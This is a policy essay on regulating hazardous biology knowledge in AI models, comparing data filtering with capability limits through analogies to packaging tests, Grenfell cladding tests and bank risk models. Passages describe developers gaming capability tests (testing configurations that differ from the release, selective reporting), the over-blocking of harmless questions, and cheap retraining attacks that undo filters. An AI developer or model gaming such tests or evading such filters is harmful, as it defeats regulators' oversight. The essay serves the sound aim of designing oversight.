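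In the child test, a tester sits with two children aged 42 to 51 months in a familiar place, such as their nursery school, and asks each to open a package. After five minutes, the tester shows them how to open it, tells them they can use their teeth if they haven't tried that, and gives them five more minutes. To pass, a package must defeat at least 85% of the children tested before the demonstration and at least 80% over the full ten minutes.

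The test begins with 50 children and continues only if the result is unclear:

| Children tested so far | Pass: openings in first 5 minutes | Pass: openings in 10 minutes | Fail: openings in first 5 minutes | Fail: openings in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Up to 3 | Up to 5 | 11 or more | 15 or more |
| 100 | Up to 10 | Up to 15 | 19 or more | 25 or more |
| 150 | Up to 18 | Up to 25 | 26 or more | 35 or more |
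| 200 | Up to 30 | Up to 40 | 31 or more | 41 or more |

Most packages also have to pass a test with 100 adults aged 50 to 70. At least 90 of them must open the package within five minutes, and then open and properly close an identical one within a minute. Anyone who fails the five-minute test and also can't manage two ordinary packages is replaced. The adults were younger until the Commission changed the panel in 1995, and EPA, which has similar rules for pesticides, agreed that more people would buy and properly use child-resistant packages if they were easier for adults to open.

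Manufacturers can run these panels themselves. The regulations only recommend that they send the Commission a summary of the results, but require them to send a sample of the package. For years the Commission has also hired contractors to test packages. No single tester may test more than 30% of the children in a group, and no more than 20% of the children may come from one site. These limits make it harder for a careless or biased tester to decide the outcome.

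### Did the packaging save lives?

Poisoning by drugs and household chemicals killed 216 American children under five in 1972 and 17 in 2018, according to *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities From 1972 Through 2018* (Qin, 2020). These figures don't show how much child-resistant packaging helped. Deaths had already dropped to 135 by 1974, the year the packaging requirement was extended to prescription drugs. Aspirin had needed safety caps since 1972, which may explain part of that early drop. Officials also twice changed how they classify causes of death, and Qin could not tell how many of the deaths packaging might have prevented.

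Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the Commission, tried in 1996 to isolate the effect of child-resistant packaging. He credited it with a 45% reduction in children's deaths from prescription drugs, or about 460 lives saved since 1974, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996). His estimate should be treated with some caution because he worked for the agency whose rule he was assessing.

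The economist W. Kip Viscusi had reached a very different conclusion in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985). He found no downward shift in poisoning rates for products with safety caps, and more poisonings from related products without them. He attributed this partly to a "lulling effect", in which parents trusted the caps too much or left them off because they were a nuisance. He acknowledged that he couldn't separate the rule's effect from other changes in the 1970s.

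Rodgers counted deaths and Viscusi counted poisonings, so both could be partly right. A cap that slows a child down may prevent a fatal dose without preventing the poisoning. In an experiment described in *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions*, Viscusi and Cavallo (1994) gave 200 people child-resistant cigarette lighters. The participants thought the lighters were safer, but there was no clear sign that they overestimated the improvement.

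Safety packaging stops protecting children once someone takes the pills out of it. In *Circumstances Involved in Unsupervised Solid Dose Medication Exposures Among Young Children*, Agarwal, Lovegrove and colleagues studied 4,496 calls to American poison centres in 2017. In 51.5% of the cases involving prescription drugs, somebody had already removed the pills from their original packaging. Medicine moved to another container was usually in a pill organiser or a sandwich bag.

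### What an AI trial could borrow from the child panel

A trial of how much a model helps novices resembles the child panel, because both give ordinary people a product and count how many succeed. But the panel takes ten minutes per child, while Hong's volunteers worked for eight weeks. The panel also needs no control group, because the law caps the share of children who may succeed. And a small sample is often enough. If 40% of children can open a package within ten minutes, testing the first 50 will lead to its rejection about 95% of the time. The second draft of clause B instead depends on a small difference between two groups that may both have low success rates, and measuring that takes hundreds of people.

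The packaging rule also allows more uncertainty than clause B. A package passes if 40 of 200 children open it, although the true rate could easily be above 20%. Paragraph (7) of clause B requires the whole 95% interval to be below the limit, a standard that a package would fail with more than about 28 openings. Legislators have less reason to accept the looser rule for an open-weight model than for bottle caps, where each failure endangers one household and the manufacturer can change the cap.

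Some features of the test would still transfer well. The children on the panel are older than most of those at risk. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, 71.6% of the cases involved children aged two or younger. An AI trial could similarly use volunteers with somewhat more training than the novices the law is aimed at. A model that gave these volunteers little help would probably give less experienced people little help too, but this would need checking because experts may gain less from a model than beginners do.

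The adult panel is perhaps the most useful feature to copy. Clause B limits what a model can do for novices, but it doesn't protect researchers from a model that refuses to discuss viruses or lacks any knowledge of them. A second panel of working biologists could try ordinary research tasks with the model, and the law could set a minimum level of usefulness. The regulator would have to decide what counts as ordinary, and the two panels' requirements could conflict. If no model could meet both, legislators would at least know how much the limit hinders science.

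Packaging law also has an exception for people who have trouble opening child-resistant packages. A manufacturer may sell one size of a product in an ordinary package if it also supplies a child-resistant one and labels the ordinary one for households without young children. The nearest AI equivalent is O'Brien's idea of reserving the full model for registered biologists. A label would be too weak to restrict access to the model, because the people the restriction is meant to stop would ignore it.

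The Act's ban on prescribed designs is an argument against requiring filtering only where a cheap and decisive test exists. Multiple-choice questions come close to such a test for limits on what a model knows. No comparable test exists yet for limits on how much a model can help novices, so the packaging example gives little reason to rule out a prescribed method there. Filtering can also be bypassed, because users can give a filtered model the missing documents, much as parents can move pills from a child-resistant package into a sandwich bag.

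### How cladding makers used their fire tests

In June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, and killed 72 people. The regulations required external walls to "adequately" resist the spread of fire, according to the Welsh Government's *Explanatory Memorandum to The Building (Amendment) (Wales)*. This performance standard set no numerical limit. Under official guidance, the designer of a tall building could meet it by choosing materials that barely burn, or by relying on a test in which a laboratory builds a full-size section of wall, lights a fire at the bottom and measures how far the heat travels. A company that wanted to sell combustible insulation for tall buildings could pay for such a test and choose the design of the wall.

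The Grenfell inquiry's final report, published in 2024, found "systematic dishonesty" among the manufacturers, according to the BBC's *Grenfell's 'path to disaster' that led to 72 deaths*. Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, "embarked on a dishonest scheme" to mislead customers, Inside Housing reported. Its insulation failed a full-size test in 2014 and passed a second one with fire-resistant boards added to the test wall, but Celotex's marketing did not mention the boards. Kingspan, a competitor whose insulation made up a small part of the tower's wall, kept citing a 2005 test pass after changing the product.

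Arconic made the cladding panels and commissioned fire tests in which they performed badly, but it did not give the results to the BBA, the private body that certified the panels, according to ARCH's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report published*. The BBA then made statements that Arconic knew were false.

An AI developer could do the same things with a capability test:

| What the manufacturer did | What an AI developer might do | A possible rule |
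|---|---|---|
| Celotex added protection to the test wall | Test a model with safeguards that the released version lacks | Testers choose the configuration |
| Kingspan changed the product after the test | Train the model further after it passes | Retest after any further training |
| Arconic withheld bad results | Run many tests and report the best ones | Register tests in advance and report every result |

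The second rule is fairly easy to enforce for open-weight models. The testers can publish a hash, a short code computed from the model's files, and anyone who downloads the model can check that the code matches. Companies adjust closed models much more often, sometimes only by changing the instructions the model receives before each conversation. A regulator can't order a laboratory trial for each of these changes, so the rule would need to define which ones are large enough to require one.

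The bodies that should have caught the manufacturers failed to do so. The Building Research Establishment, which ran many of the tests, was a government laboratory until its privatisation in 1997, which exposed it to "unscrupulous product manufacturers", according to ARCH's summary. According to ASIS International, the inquiry also found that product certifiers did not stick to their own checks and that local authorities' building-control service was open to manipulation. These failures support clause B's requirement that the regulator appoint the testers.

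The performance standard was at most part of the reason for the Grenfell disaster. Nobody had run a full-size fire test on the combination of panels and insulation used there, so the wall had not passed the test that could have shown it to be safe. The government also knew about the dangers of this kind of cladding and did not act. A performance standard with independent testing, full disclosure and a regulator willing to intervene could have had a very different result. A legislature that can't expect these safeguards should be more doubtful about capability limits.

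### From a fire test to a ban

In 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the external walls of new residential blocks. The ban applies to buildings that contain flats, or certain other accommodation such as care homes, and have a storey at least 18 metres above the ground, according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Building (Amendment) Regulations 2018* (2018). With some exemptions, the walls may contain only materials in the top two European fire classes. The lower of the two, A2-s1, d0, allows very little combustion and smoke, and no burning droplets. For these buildings, a manufacturer can no longer avoid the restriction by passing a full-size test.

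Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer who reviewed the building rules for the government after the fire, recommended a system based on outcomes and clearer responsibility in her May 2018 report. She did not call for a ban, but ministers wanted one because builders and residents could understand it at once and manufacturers would find it hard to argue with.

The ban still depends on laboratory tests to assign each material to a fire class. *Ban on combustible materials in external wall systems*, the government's impact assessment, cites the standard for these tests as BS EN 13501-1. But the tests use small samples of one material, so a manufacturer has much less freedom to arrange a favourable wall. The regulator accepted a less accurate rule, since a few combustible materials may be safe in a well-designed wall, in exchange for a test that is harder to manipulate. Builders who work with structural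 timber have objected because the ban covers timber in external walls even if the design as a whole resists fire well.

If AI developers were caught manipulating capability tests, a legislature might turn to a filtering requirement in the same way. The building ban suggests that this would work only if inspectors can reliably identify the forbidden material and adequate substitutes exist. A laboratory can classify a piece of insulation without knowing which building it is for, but the danger of a paragraph about viruses depends partly on what else is in the model's training data. Builders could switch to mineral wool, which doesn't burn, but nobody has shown that a large model can lose most of its knowledge of hazardous biology and still be useful to professional biologists.

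A filter is also less complete than the ban. A wall with no combustible material can't feed a fire, but some hazardous text gets through any filter. A developer that would rig a capability test might also falsify its training logs, which are harder to check than insulation.

The government has since had to revise the ban's boundaries. After a review, it put forward regulations to cover hotels, hostels and boarding houses, and added guidance for residential buildings between 11 and 18 metres, according to *Review of the ban on combustible materials*. An AI law with a threshold based on computing power would probably need similar revisions as smaller models become as capable as the ones the threshold was written for.

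### Methods that count as proof

Complying with a performance standard can be expensive, so many laws add a "deemed-to-satisfy" route, as Australia's National Construction Code calls it. Under that code, a builder can follow detailed provisions that the law accepts as meeting the performance requirements, or propose another design and provide evidence that it performs well enough. Most builders of ordinary houses have no reason to pay for fire modelling, and an architect with an unusual design can still make a case for it. England's official guidance gives builders less protection, because following it is evidence of compliance but does not guarantee it.

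The European Union uses a similar idea for many products, including toys and machinery. The legislation sets broad safety requirements, and European standards bodies work out the details at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a "harmonised standard" in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). A toy maker can generally certify its own product if it follows the relevant standards in full, but if it uses a different approach, an independent body must examine the toy.

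Authorities can still take a dangerous product off the market despite the presumption, and a member state can object to a standard it thinks is inadequate. If the objection succeeds, the Commission withdraws or restricts the presumption. Regulators can therefore correct a bad standard without amending the law, although products that relied on it may already be in people's homes.

The EU's AI Act uses the same mechanism. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models can rely on the Code of Practice until a harmonised standard exists, after which a provider that follows the standard will be presumed to meet the duties it covers. If the standard described an acceptable way to filter training data, filtering could become an accepted route to compliance without becoming compulsory. The drawback of this flexibility is that companies help write the standards and can send more experts to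 the meetings than public-interest groups can.

A deemed-to-satisfy route could help small AI developers most. A trial big enough to prove compliance with clause B might cost $24 million, while O'Brien's filter took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. If small developers could use an approved filter instead of running the trial, the capability limit would favour the richest companies less.

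This approach works only if the approved method reliably produces the required result. Engineers have decades of evidence about which walls stop a fire. For AI, there is reasonable evidence that a strict filter keeps a small model close to chance on written tests, so an approved filter could probably substitute for a limit on knowledge in models of that size. It could not yet substitute for a limit on how much a model helps novices, because a filtered model can still look things up. The law should therefore let the regulator test a filtered model even if its filter is approved, and withdraw approval from a filter that stops working as models grow. For open-weight models, the regulator would have to run that test after the retraining in Schedule 4 and before release.

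### Banks that calculate their own risk

A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, money from its owners that absorbs losses when borrowers default or investments fall in value. Riskier loans require more capital, so someone has to estimate the risk. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international standards, has let large banks use their own models to estimate the risk of their trading since 1996 and of their loans since the Basel II reforms of the 2000s. A supervisor has to approve the model first.

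For trading, the supervisor can check the model by back-testing, which compares the bank's daily loss estimates with its actual results over 250 trading days, about a year. Each estimate, called the value at risk, is the loss the bank expects to exceed on only 1% of days. An accurate model should therefore produce about 2.5 exceptions, days when the loss was bigger than the estimate. Up to four exceptions bring no penalty. At five, the multiplier that determines how much capital the bank must hold for trading goes up by about 13%. It continues to rise until it is a third higher at ten exceptions, when the supervisor presumes that the model is faulty.

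Even with 250 observations, the test makes quite a few mistakes. An accurate model will have five or more exceptions in about 11% of years. A model whose losses exceed the estimate on 2% of days, twice as often as the bank claims, will avoid a penalty about 44% of the time. Supervisors accept this because an inaccurate model that passes one year may fail the next.

A bank can also meet a risk limit by changing the model it uses to measure risk. In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's investment office was exceeding its limit on value at risk. It switched to a new model that cut the reported figure by about half, and its trades later lost at least $6.2 billion, according to a 2013 US Senate investigation. The case supports the proposal that changes to an AI capability limit should apply only to AI models that nobody has tested yet.

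Loans are harder to back-test because the capital formula is supposed to cover the losses in 999 years out of 1,000, and no bank has records that long. Supervisors can check parts of the estimate, such as how many borrowers default, but only after the loans have had time to go bad. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studied German banks as they moved to internal models and found that the banks systematically understated risk. More borrowers defaulted than the models had predicted, and the banks with more to gain from low estimates understated the risk more.

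They also found that banks charged higher interest rates on loans whose capital requirement came from an internal model, which suggests that loan officers knew of a risk the models left out and priced it in. An AI regulator could look for the same kind of inconsistency. If a developer's sales staff tell drug companies that a model can guide a junior technician through a failed experiment, but the developer writes in its safety report that the model gives novices little practical help, the regulator should ask for an explanation.

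### The output floor

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed to limit how much banks can reduce their capital requirements by using their own models. Under the output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital it must hold, must be at least 72.5% of the total under a standard method with weights set by regulators. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's own models give €50 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion once the floor is fully in force.

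The EU is phasing in the floor, which started at 50% in 2025, rose to 55% in 2026 and will reach 72.5% in 2030, with some relief for certain loans after that. At the 2026 level, the bank in the example would use €55 billion. The United Kingdom plans to introduce the floor in January 2027. The United States has had a different floor since 2010, when Congress barred regulators from setting capital requirements for large banks below those that apply to banks generally.

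A capability limit could have a floor as well. The developer would run its own detailed study of how much the model helps novices, and the regulator would roughly estimate the same effect from the model's scores on a few standard tests. Suppose the developer reports a rise of 3 percentage points, the standard estimate is 10, and the floor is 72.5% of the standard estimate. The rise would then count as 7.25 points, which is over the limit of 5 in clause B. Better evidence could still lower the developer's counted figure, but not below the floor.

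This would work only if the standard estimate were at least roughly right. Regulators have long records of defaults to base loan weights on, but there have been far too few trials with novices to do the same for AI. A floor also weakens the reward for real improvements. A bank already at the floor gains nothing by measuring a safe loan more accurately, and similarly, a developer at the floor would gain nothing from safety work that the standard tests don't detect. A floor is more practical for filtering, because the regulator could cap the recall it credits to a developer at the level measured in the regulator's own test with planted documents.

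Back-testing also transfers to one part of AI safety. The developer of a closed model can predict how often people will get past its screening, and testers can check that prediction, whereas mass-casualty attacks are too rare for predictions to be compared with a yearly count. If the developer claims a rate of 1%, testers could make 250 varied attempts and impose extra requirements if five or more succeed. The statistics are the same as for a bank if the attempts are independent. In practice they won't be, because someone who finds one way past the screening can use it again, so a single success may matter much more than one bad day on the markets.

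The consequences of error also differ. A bank that slightly understates its risk holds slightly too little capital, and its supervisor can demand more the next year. Nobody can correct an open-weight release that way, so letting the firm calculate the result is most defensible for closed models, with a regulator checking the calculation against outside evidence.

### Screening for dirty money

Banks also have to screen for money laundering, and here the law prescribes much of the process. They must check who their customers are, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. As with hazardous text, the target is rare and most of what looks suspicious is innocent. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for American banks, surveyed 19 institutions about their work in 2017. The banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, roughly one for every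 25 alerts. For the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports. The group wanted lighter rules, and a report can be useful without a follow-up, so these figures may make the system look worse than it is. But a bank can face a large fine for missing a criminal and usually faces none for reporting an innocent customer or closing their account, so it has good reason to be overcautious. A filtering requirement that punished only missed material would likewise push developers to delete ordinary biology, which is why the second draft of clause A also limits false positives. The analogy is weaker for reviewing alerts, because a bank can have a person look at each one before it reports anything, whereas a developer that filters trillions of tokens has to let a program make nearly all the decisions. A capability limit would avoid the incentive to over-filter training data, but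 a developer that screens conversations to comply with it would have the same incentive to block harmless questions.

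## Choosing between the two rules, or combining them

Which rule suits a model depends on whether anyone can measure the result, whether one method works for every developer, and whether a developer can undo a failure. The answers differ so much between kinds of model that a law should probably treat each kind separately.

| | Closed general model | Open-weight general model | Specialised biological model |
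|---|---|---|---|
| Can testers measure the result? | Well enough, with the safeguards running | Only roughly, and only after retraining | They can score its predictions, but not its value to a weapon-maker |
| Does one method suit every developer? | No | More nearly, because few safeguards survive release | Filtering is easy to define but cheap to undo |
| Can the developer undo a failure? | For future users, while the weights stay secret | No | Not after it publishes the weights |
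| Verdict | Capability limit on the deployed system, with filtering optional | Filtering and a capability limit together | Capability threshold that triggers controlled access |

### A closed general model served online

When a company runs a large chatbot on its own servers, the deployed system is easier to test than the bare model. A trial of the bare model might need close to a thousand volunteers in each group, whereas testers can attack the deployed system's screening hundreds of times and count how often they get through. The company can also keep monitoring it after release, because every conversation passes through its servers.

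No single method suits all such companies. Some train on another model's outputs, most give their models search tools, and Anthropic has tried filtering but prefers to screen conversations. These companies can also correct most failures by updating their classifiers or withdrawing the model. But someone who has already obtained a working laboratory protocol will still have it after the correction, so companies still have to test their models before release.

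These facts favour a capability limit on the deployed system, an option available only to companies that meet a set standard for protecting their model weights. Filtering should be optional, though some companies may still want it. O'Brien and colleagues expect that classifiers will never stop every attack. They also note that if a model still shows no hazardous knowledge after many kinds of tampering, this is strong evidence that it lacks the capability, which would help its developer persuade a regulator.

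The verdict depends on the weights staying secret and the screening working. If thieves were confirmed to have taken a leading model's weights, or if attackers in tests regularly got past the screening faster than companies could repair it, that would be a reason to treat similar models as if their developers had published them. Filtering would also become easier to justify if someone trained a commercial-size model on strictly filtered data and working biologists found it almost as useful as the unfiltered one. The law could then require a filter as a second layer of protection without hindering science much.

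### An open-weight general model

Filtering is one of the few safeguards that last once a company publishes a model's weights, so a rule requiring it suits developers who release weights better than those who keep their models closed. But a company that starts from another developer's weights should have to filter only the training data it adds.

Tests after retraining give only a lower bound on the danger, and nobody can recall the model if they miss something.

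It isn't clear how much protection the filter adds. The computing for one of O'Brien's retraining attacks costs only about $50, so the protection depends largely on how hard it is to get good data. Based on the cost of the WMDP datasets, O'Brien's team thinks that collecting enough data could take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help, though it acknowledges that nobody understands how the effort spent on such a dataset affects the result. Needing that much money and help might stop a lone amateur but would not stop a state.

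For these models, the law should require both a filter and a test after retraining, because the test may miss a danger that nobody can correct later. Models that score low on a cheap written test when given a search tool could be exempt. Clause A should keep its "equivalent method" paragraph so that developers can use gradient masking or GRAM if these prove as good as filtering.

The evidence for the filter comes from models far smaller than the leading open-weight ones, so this verdict could easily change. If a trial found that a large filtered model with a search tool helped novices almost as much as an unfiltered one, the filter would bring too little benefit to justify its drawbacks, and the law should keep only the limit. If testers learned to predict reliably what attackers would get a model to do in the years after its release, the limit would be enough on its own. The rule would achieve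 less if foreign developers had already published equally capable unfiltered models, although it could still matter for the next generation of models.

The filtering requirement should cover knowledge and not behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data with toxic text filtered out, and the models did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that a model learns precise facts from a small set of documents but can pick up a tendency to be abusive without any particular document. A legislature that added hate speech to Schedule 1 would be relying on much weaker evidence than it has for hazardous knowledge.

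### A specialised biological model

A filter is much easier to define for proteins than for text, because databases label each protein with its source organism. Maiwald and colleagues used these labels to draw up six nested lists, from all viral proteins and their close relatives down to influenza A alone. Schedule 1 could adopt one of these lists, and an inspector could check a dataset against it with a short program.

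Testing these models is also cheap, because testers can compare predictions with published laboratory results and need no volunteers. But a good prediction score is only loosely related to the feared harm, which is that the models could help someone design a new pathogen. That person would probably be a trained biologist, so testers would learn little from a trial with novices.

A regulator could also afford to train a filtered model for comparison, which is impractical for the largest chatbots. The biggest model in the study has 3 billion parameters and trained on about 315 billion tokens. Training a second copy would cost roughly $19,000 in computing, based on the team's prices and the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

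Unfortunately, undoing the filter costs far less. The team's highest estimate, $79, was for restoring the model's general ability to predict viral sequences. Restoring its predictions about mutations, which are closer to what a designer would want, took about a third as much computing, or roughly $16 to $23. Retraining made the model slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but in the 650-million-parameter version this loss was less than a tenth of what it regained on viral ones.

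Developers usually publish the weights of these models, and most of the filtered-out sequences are public. Testing after retraining on those sequences would therefore give the filtered and unfiltered versions similar scores. A capability limit would ban both or allow both, so filtering would not help a developer comply.

The better rule is a capability threshold that triggers controlled access. Developers of models above the threshold would keep the weights on their own servers and check who their users are, while anyone could publish the weights of a model below it. This would inconvenience laboratories that adapt models to their own data, although developers could offer adaptation as a service. The threshold would have to be higher than what published models can already do, or it would restrict access without reducing the danger.

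The conclusion would change if filters became expensive to undo. The cost of restoring the general ability rose three- to sixfold between the 650-million and 3-billion-parameter models. If that trend continued up to a model a hundred times larger than the biggest one tested, the cost would be between $1,300 and $16,000. This is a crude extrapolation from two model sizes, and many laboratories could afford even the higher figure. Controlling the missing data could matter more, but it would work only for unpublished sequences.

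### Leaving risk management to the developer

Some scholars think both rules are the wrong approach. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) compare a general AI model to a Swiss army knife that can change the shape of its own blades. A regulator that prescribed a model's design would have to foresee uses that even the developer doesn't expect and keep up with models that differ in structure, training and data.

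Coglianese and Crum think performance standards suit tools with one job and a measurable outcome. A restaurant might use a model to take orders, which is easy to test. If the restaurant then lets the model answer questions about allergies, a mistake could kill someone, and the old test doesn't cover those answers. For general models, Coglianese and Crum would instead rely on management-based rules backed by audits.

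A second paper, Coglianese and Crum's *Leashes, not guardrails*, contrasts fixed barriers with a leash, which allows movement as long as somebody holds the other end. It cites evidence that leash-like rules have worked elsewhere. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that made factories plan how to prevent it, and foodborne illness fell after food companies had to plan for hazards.

The argument is strongest for AI risks as a whole, and hazardous knowledge is a much narrower problem. The two authors accept that a specific rule can accompany risk management where the cause of a problem is clear. For example, a law might require chatbots to mention a crisis line when a user asks about self-harm. Weapons knowledge partly meets this condition, because the harm is specific and some of the documents that contribute to it are identifiable. But the ways models acquire and supply this knowledge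 keep changing, which supports flexibility.

A limit on capability also works only while the developer controls the model. The developer of a closed model can notice a new risk and respond for as long as the model is on sale. After an open-weight release, the developer can keep updating its risk plan but can no longer apply it to the released model.

The main objection is that such rules let developers decide how much danger is acceptable. Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), and these policies influenced the laws in the EU, California and New York. The paper cites a comparison that found the policies increasingly share a structure but often differ in how specific they are. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that companies measure the extra risk from a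 model against baselines they choose themselves. Two companies could therefore each follow their own policy, yet one could release a much more dangerous model than the other.

Coglianese and Crum propose supervision, in which auditors can inspect the plans and the work behind them. A regulator can also demand more frequent monitoring from a company with a poor record, or insist on approving its plan. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Coglianese warns that this supervision has to last, because companies may take the duty seriously at first and later treat it as paperwork.

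Supervision works well against careless planning but less well against lenient goals, because an auditor can't call a plan inadequate without some idea of how much risk is too much. The legislature could set the acceptable level of risk itself and let companies decide how to stay below it, which would put a capability limit inside a management-based rule. For closed models, this may be the best way to use both.

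### From principles to rules

A legislature can leave some details for later. Schuett and colleagues would start with broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and they think requirements for training data should also "remain quite abstract for now".

People don't yet understand the full range of risks in a dataset, so a rule that is too specific could be useless or harmful. Standards bodies could recommend particular filters, but they may lack the expertise or the access to companies' data to find the risks themselves.

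Schuett and colleagues also say that more detailed rules might be preferable if adequate safety measures existed and officials could describe them, if people outside the leading companies could develop such measures equally well, and if legal certainty were a main aim. In 2024 they thought none of these conditions was generally met.

The general advice to start with principles has since become slightly less convincing for filtering. Much of the best public research on filtering comes from outside the leading companies, including from the UK AI Security Institute, though it covers only small models. Legal certainty also matters more to small developers than to OpenAI or Google. Schuett and colleagues assume that the regulated companies are rich enough to cope with vague duties, but a university group that trains a $19,000 protein model can't pay lawyers to interpret "safe and secure". The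 advice holds for large models, because adequate measures for them are still missing.

Rules don't always become more specific with time. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and moved towards broader ones from the 1990s, because by then it was clear that the details were burdensome and had not prevented serious accidents. A legislature that starts with principles should therefore set a date to review the evidence and decide whether to make them more specific.

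### Four ways to combine the rules

Few regulations are purely one type or the other, according to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. Most leave firms some but not complete discretion. A drafter of rules on hazardous knowledge could combine filtering and a capability limit in at least four ways.

**A capability limit, with filtering as a deemed-to-satisfy route**

> A developer that filters its training data by a method approved for models of that size and type meets the limit, unless a test by the regulator shows otherwise.

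This route would suit small developers best. Its main weakness is that a filter can stay approved after the evidence for it no longer applies. A filter that works in a model with 7 billion parameters may fail in one with 700 billion, and developers will resist losing an exemption they have planned around. The regulator needs its own researchers to train models of increasing size and check whether the approved filters still work.

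**Filtering only where nobody can measure capability**

> The regulator may require a class of developers to filter their training data only while no practical test predicts how much their models help novices.

Requiring filtering only where no good test of capability exists adapts the exception in the Clean Air Act. Where a good test exists, developers can choose how to meet the capability limit. But if nobody can measure a model's capability, it is also hard to show that filtering reduces it enough. This rule may even discourage better tests, since developers who find filtering cheaper than meeting a limit would have a reason to dispute each new test. The regulator would need measurement specialists, and lawyers who can defend their findings in court.

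**Both rules together**

> A developer shall not publish a model's weights unless it has complied with clause A and the model is within the limit in clause B after the retraining in Schedule 4.

OpenAI did something similar voluntarily when it filtered gpt-oss's biology data and then tested a retrained version, so a leading company can do both. Doing both is expensive, but the larger weakness is that the two protections may fail for the same reason. Suppose the test wrongly passes 20% of dangerous models and the filter leaves 30% of them dangerous. If the failures are unrelated, 6% of the models get through both. But if models can get around the filter by using a search tool, and the testers forgot to give them one, up to 20% get through, no better than with the test alone. The regulator needs data auditors as well as model testers, and the two groups should discuss what each might have missed.

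**Filter, or justify the alternative**

> A developer shall comply with clause A or submit a safety case for another method, and shall not release the model until the regulator has accepted the case.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Under this clause, a developer with an ordinary model could filter its data and skip the safety case, while a developer with a better approach could try to show that it works. However, the developer chooses the evidence and knows far more about the model than the reviewer. The clause also allows the release of a filtered model that is still dangerous, so the regulator needs a separate power to stop a release. A few senior experts could run this system if they had the authority to refuse approval, which makes it a possible starting point for a country with no testing laboratory. It would suit biological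 models only if filtering alone were not enough to permit publishing the weights.

### Who updates the rule, and how fast

Any number in the law may soon be out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That month, OpenAI introduced its o1 models, which performed better by reasoning for longer before they answered. The smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding, though its training almost certainly used less computing than the threshold.

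Letting a regulator revise the threshold helps only partly. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that somebody must also decide what to count, such as the computing used to produce synthetic data or in a training run that failed and restarted. They would rather regulate companies based on their yearly spending on AI research or computing. That makes sense for the leading chatbots, but it would miss the $19,000 protein model, so biological models need a separate trigger, such as the kind of data they learn from.

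A law could divide the work of updating like this, with the periods in brackets open to debate:

| What changes | Who changes it | How often | What the change applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The acceptable risk | Legislature | Review every [three] years | Future limits |
| The numerical limit and the baseline | Regulator, after public consultation | Every year | Models that nobody has tested yet |
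| The test tasks and methods of attack | Testing body, in secret | Every [three] months | The next test of any model |
| The hazardous subjects and approved filters | Regulator, with scientific advisers | Every [six] months | Training that starts after the change |

Elected politicians should decide how much risk the public must accept, but they can't rewrite a virology test every few months. Developers need more notice of changes to filtering rules than of changes to tests, because filtering has to happen before training. If the regulator discovers that an approved filter doesn't work, it should still withdraw the approval immediately. Developers that have already used the filter would not be breaking the law, but they would have to put their models through the capability test before release.

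Tightening a rule should be faster than loosening it, at least for open-weight models, because a delay could allow a release that nobody can reverse. This gives a cautious regulator a lot of power. To limit that power, emergency changes could expire after [90] days unless the regulator confirms them and publishes its evidence.

### A checklist for judging a draft

1. Does the draft name the knowledge it targets, or does it only say "weapons-related" and leave each developer to guess?
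2. Does it treat closed, open-weight and specialised biological models separately? If not, which of them did the drafter have in mind?
3. Who has to comply when one company pretrains a model, another retrains it and a third puts it on sale?
4. If it requires filtering, does it cover every stage of training and text written by other models? Does it set both recall and a false-positive rate, on a test set that the developer didn't choose?
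5. What happens if a developer filters properly and the model is still dangerous?
6. If it limits capability, does the limit apply to knowledge, to help for novices or to the deployed system? What is the baseline?
7. How many volunteers would it take to tell a legal model from an illegal one, and who pays for them?
8. Who loses if the result is uncertain?
9. Do testers give the model a search tool? For an open-weight model, do they also retrain it, with a realistic budget and good data, before release?
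10. Can the developer choose the testers, see the tasks or block the report?
11. Can a developer use a better method than the one in the law, and what must it prove first?
12. Has anyone checked what working biologists would lose?
13. Who can change the numbers and the lists, how quickly, and for which models?
14. What evidence would lead the legislature to repeal the rule, and is anyone responsible for collecting it?
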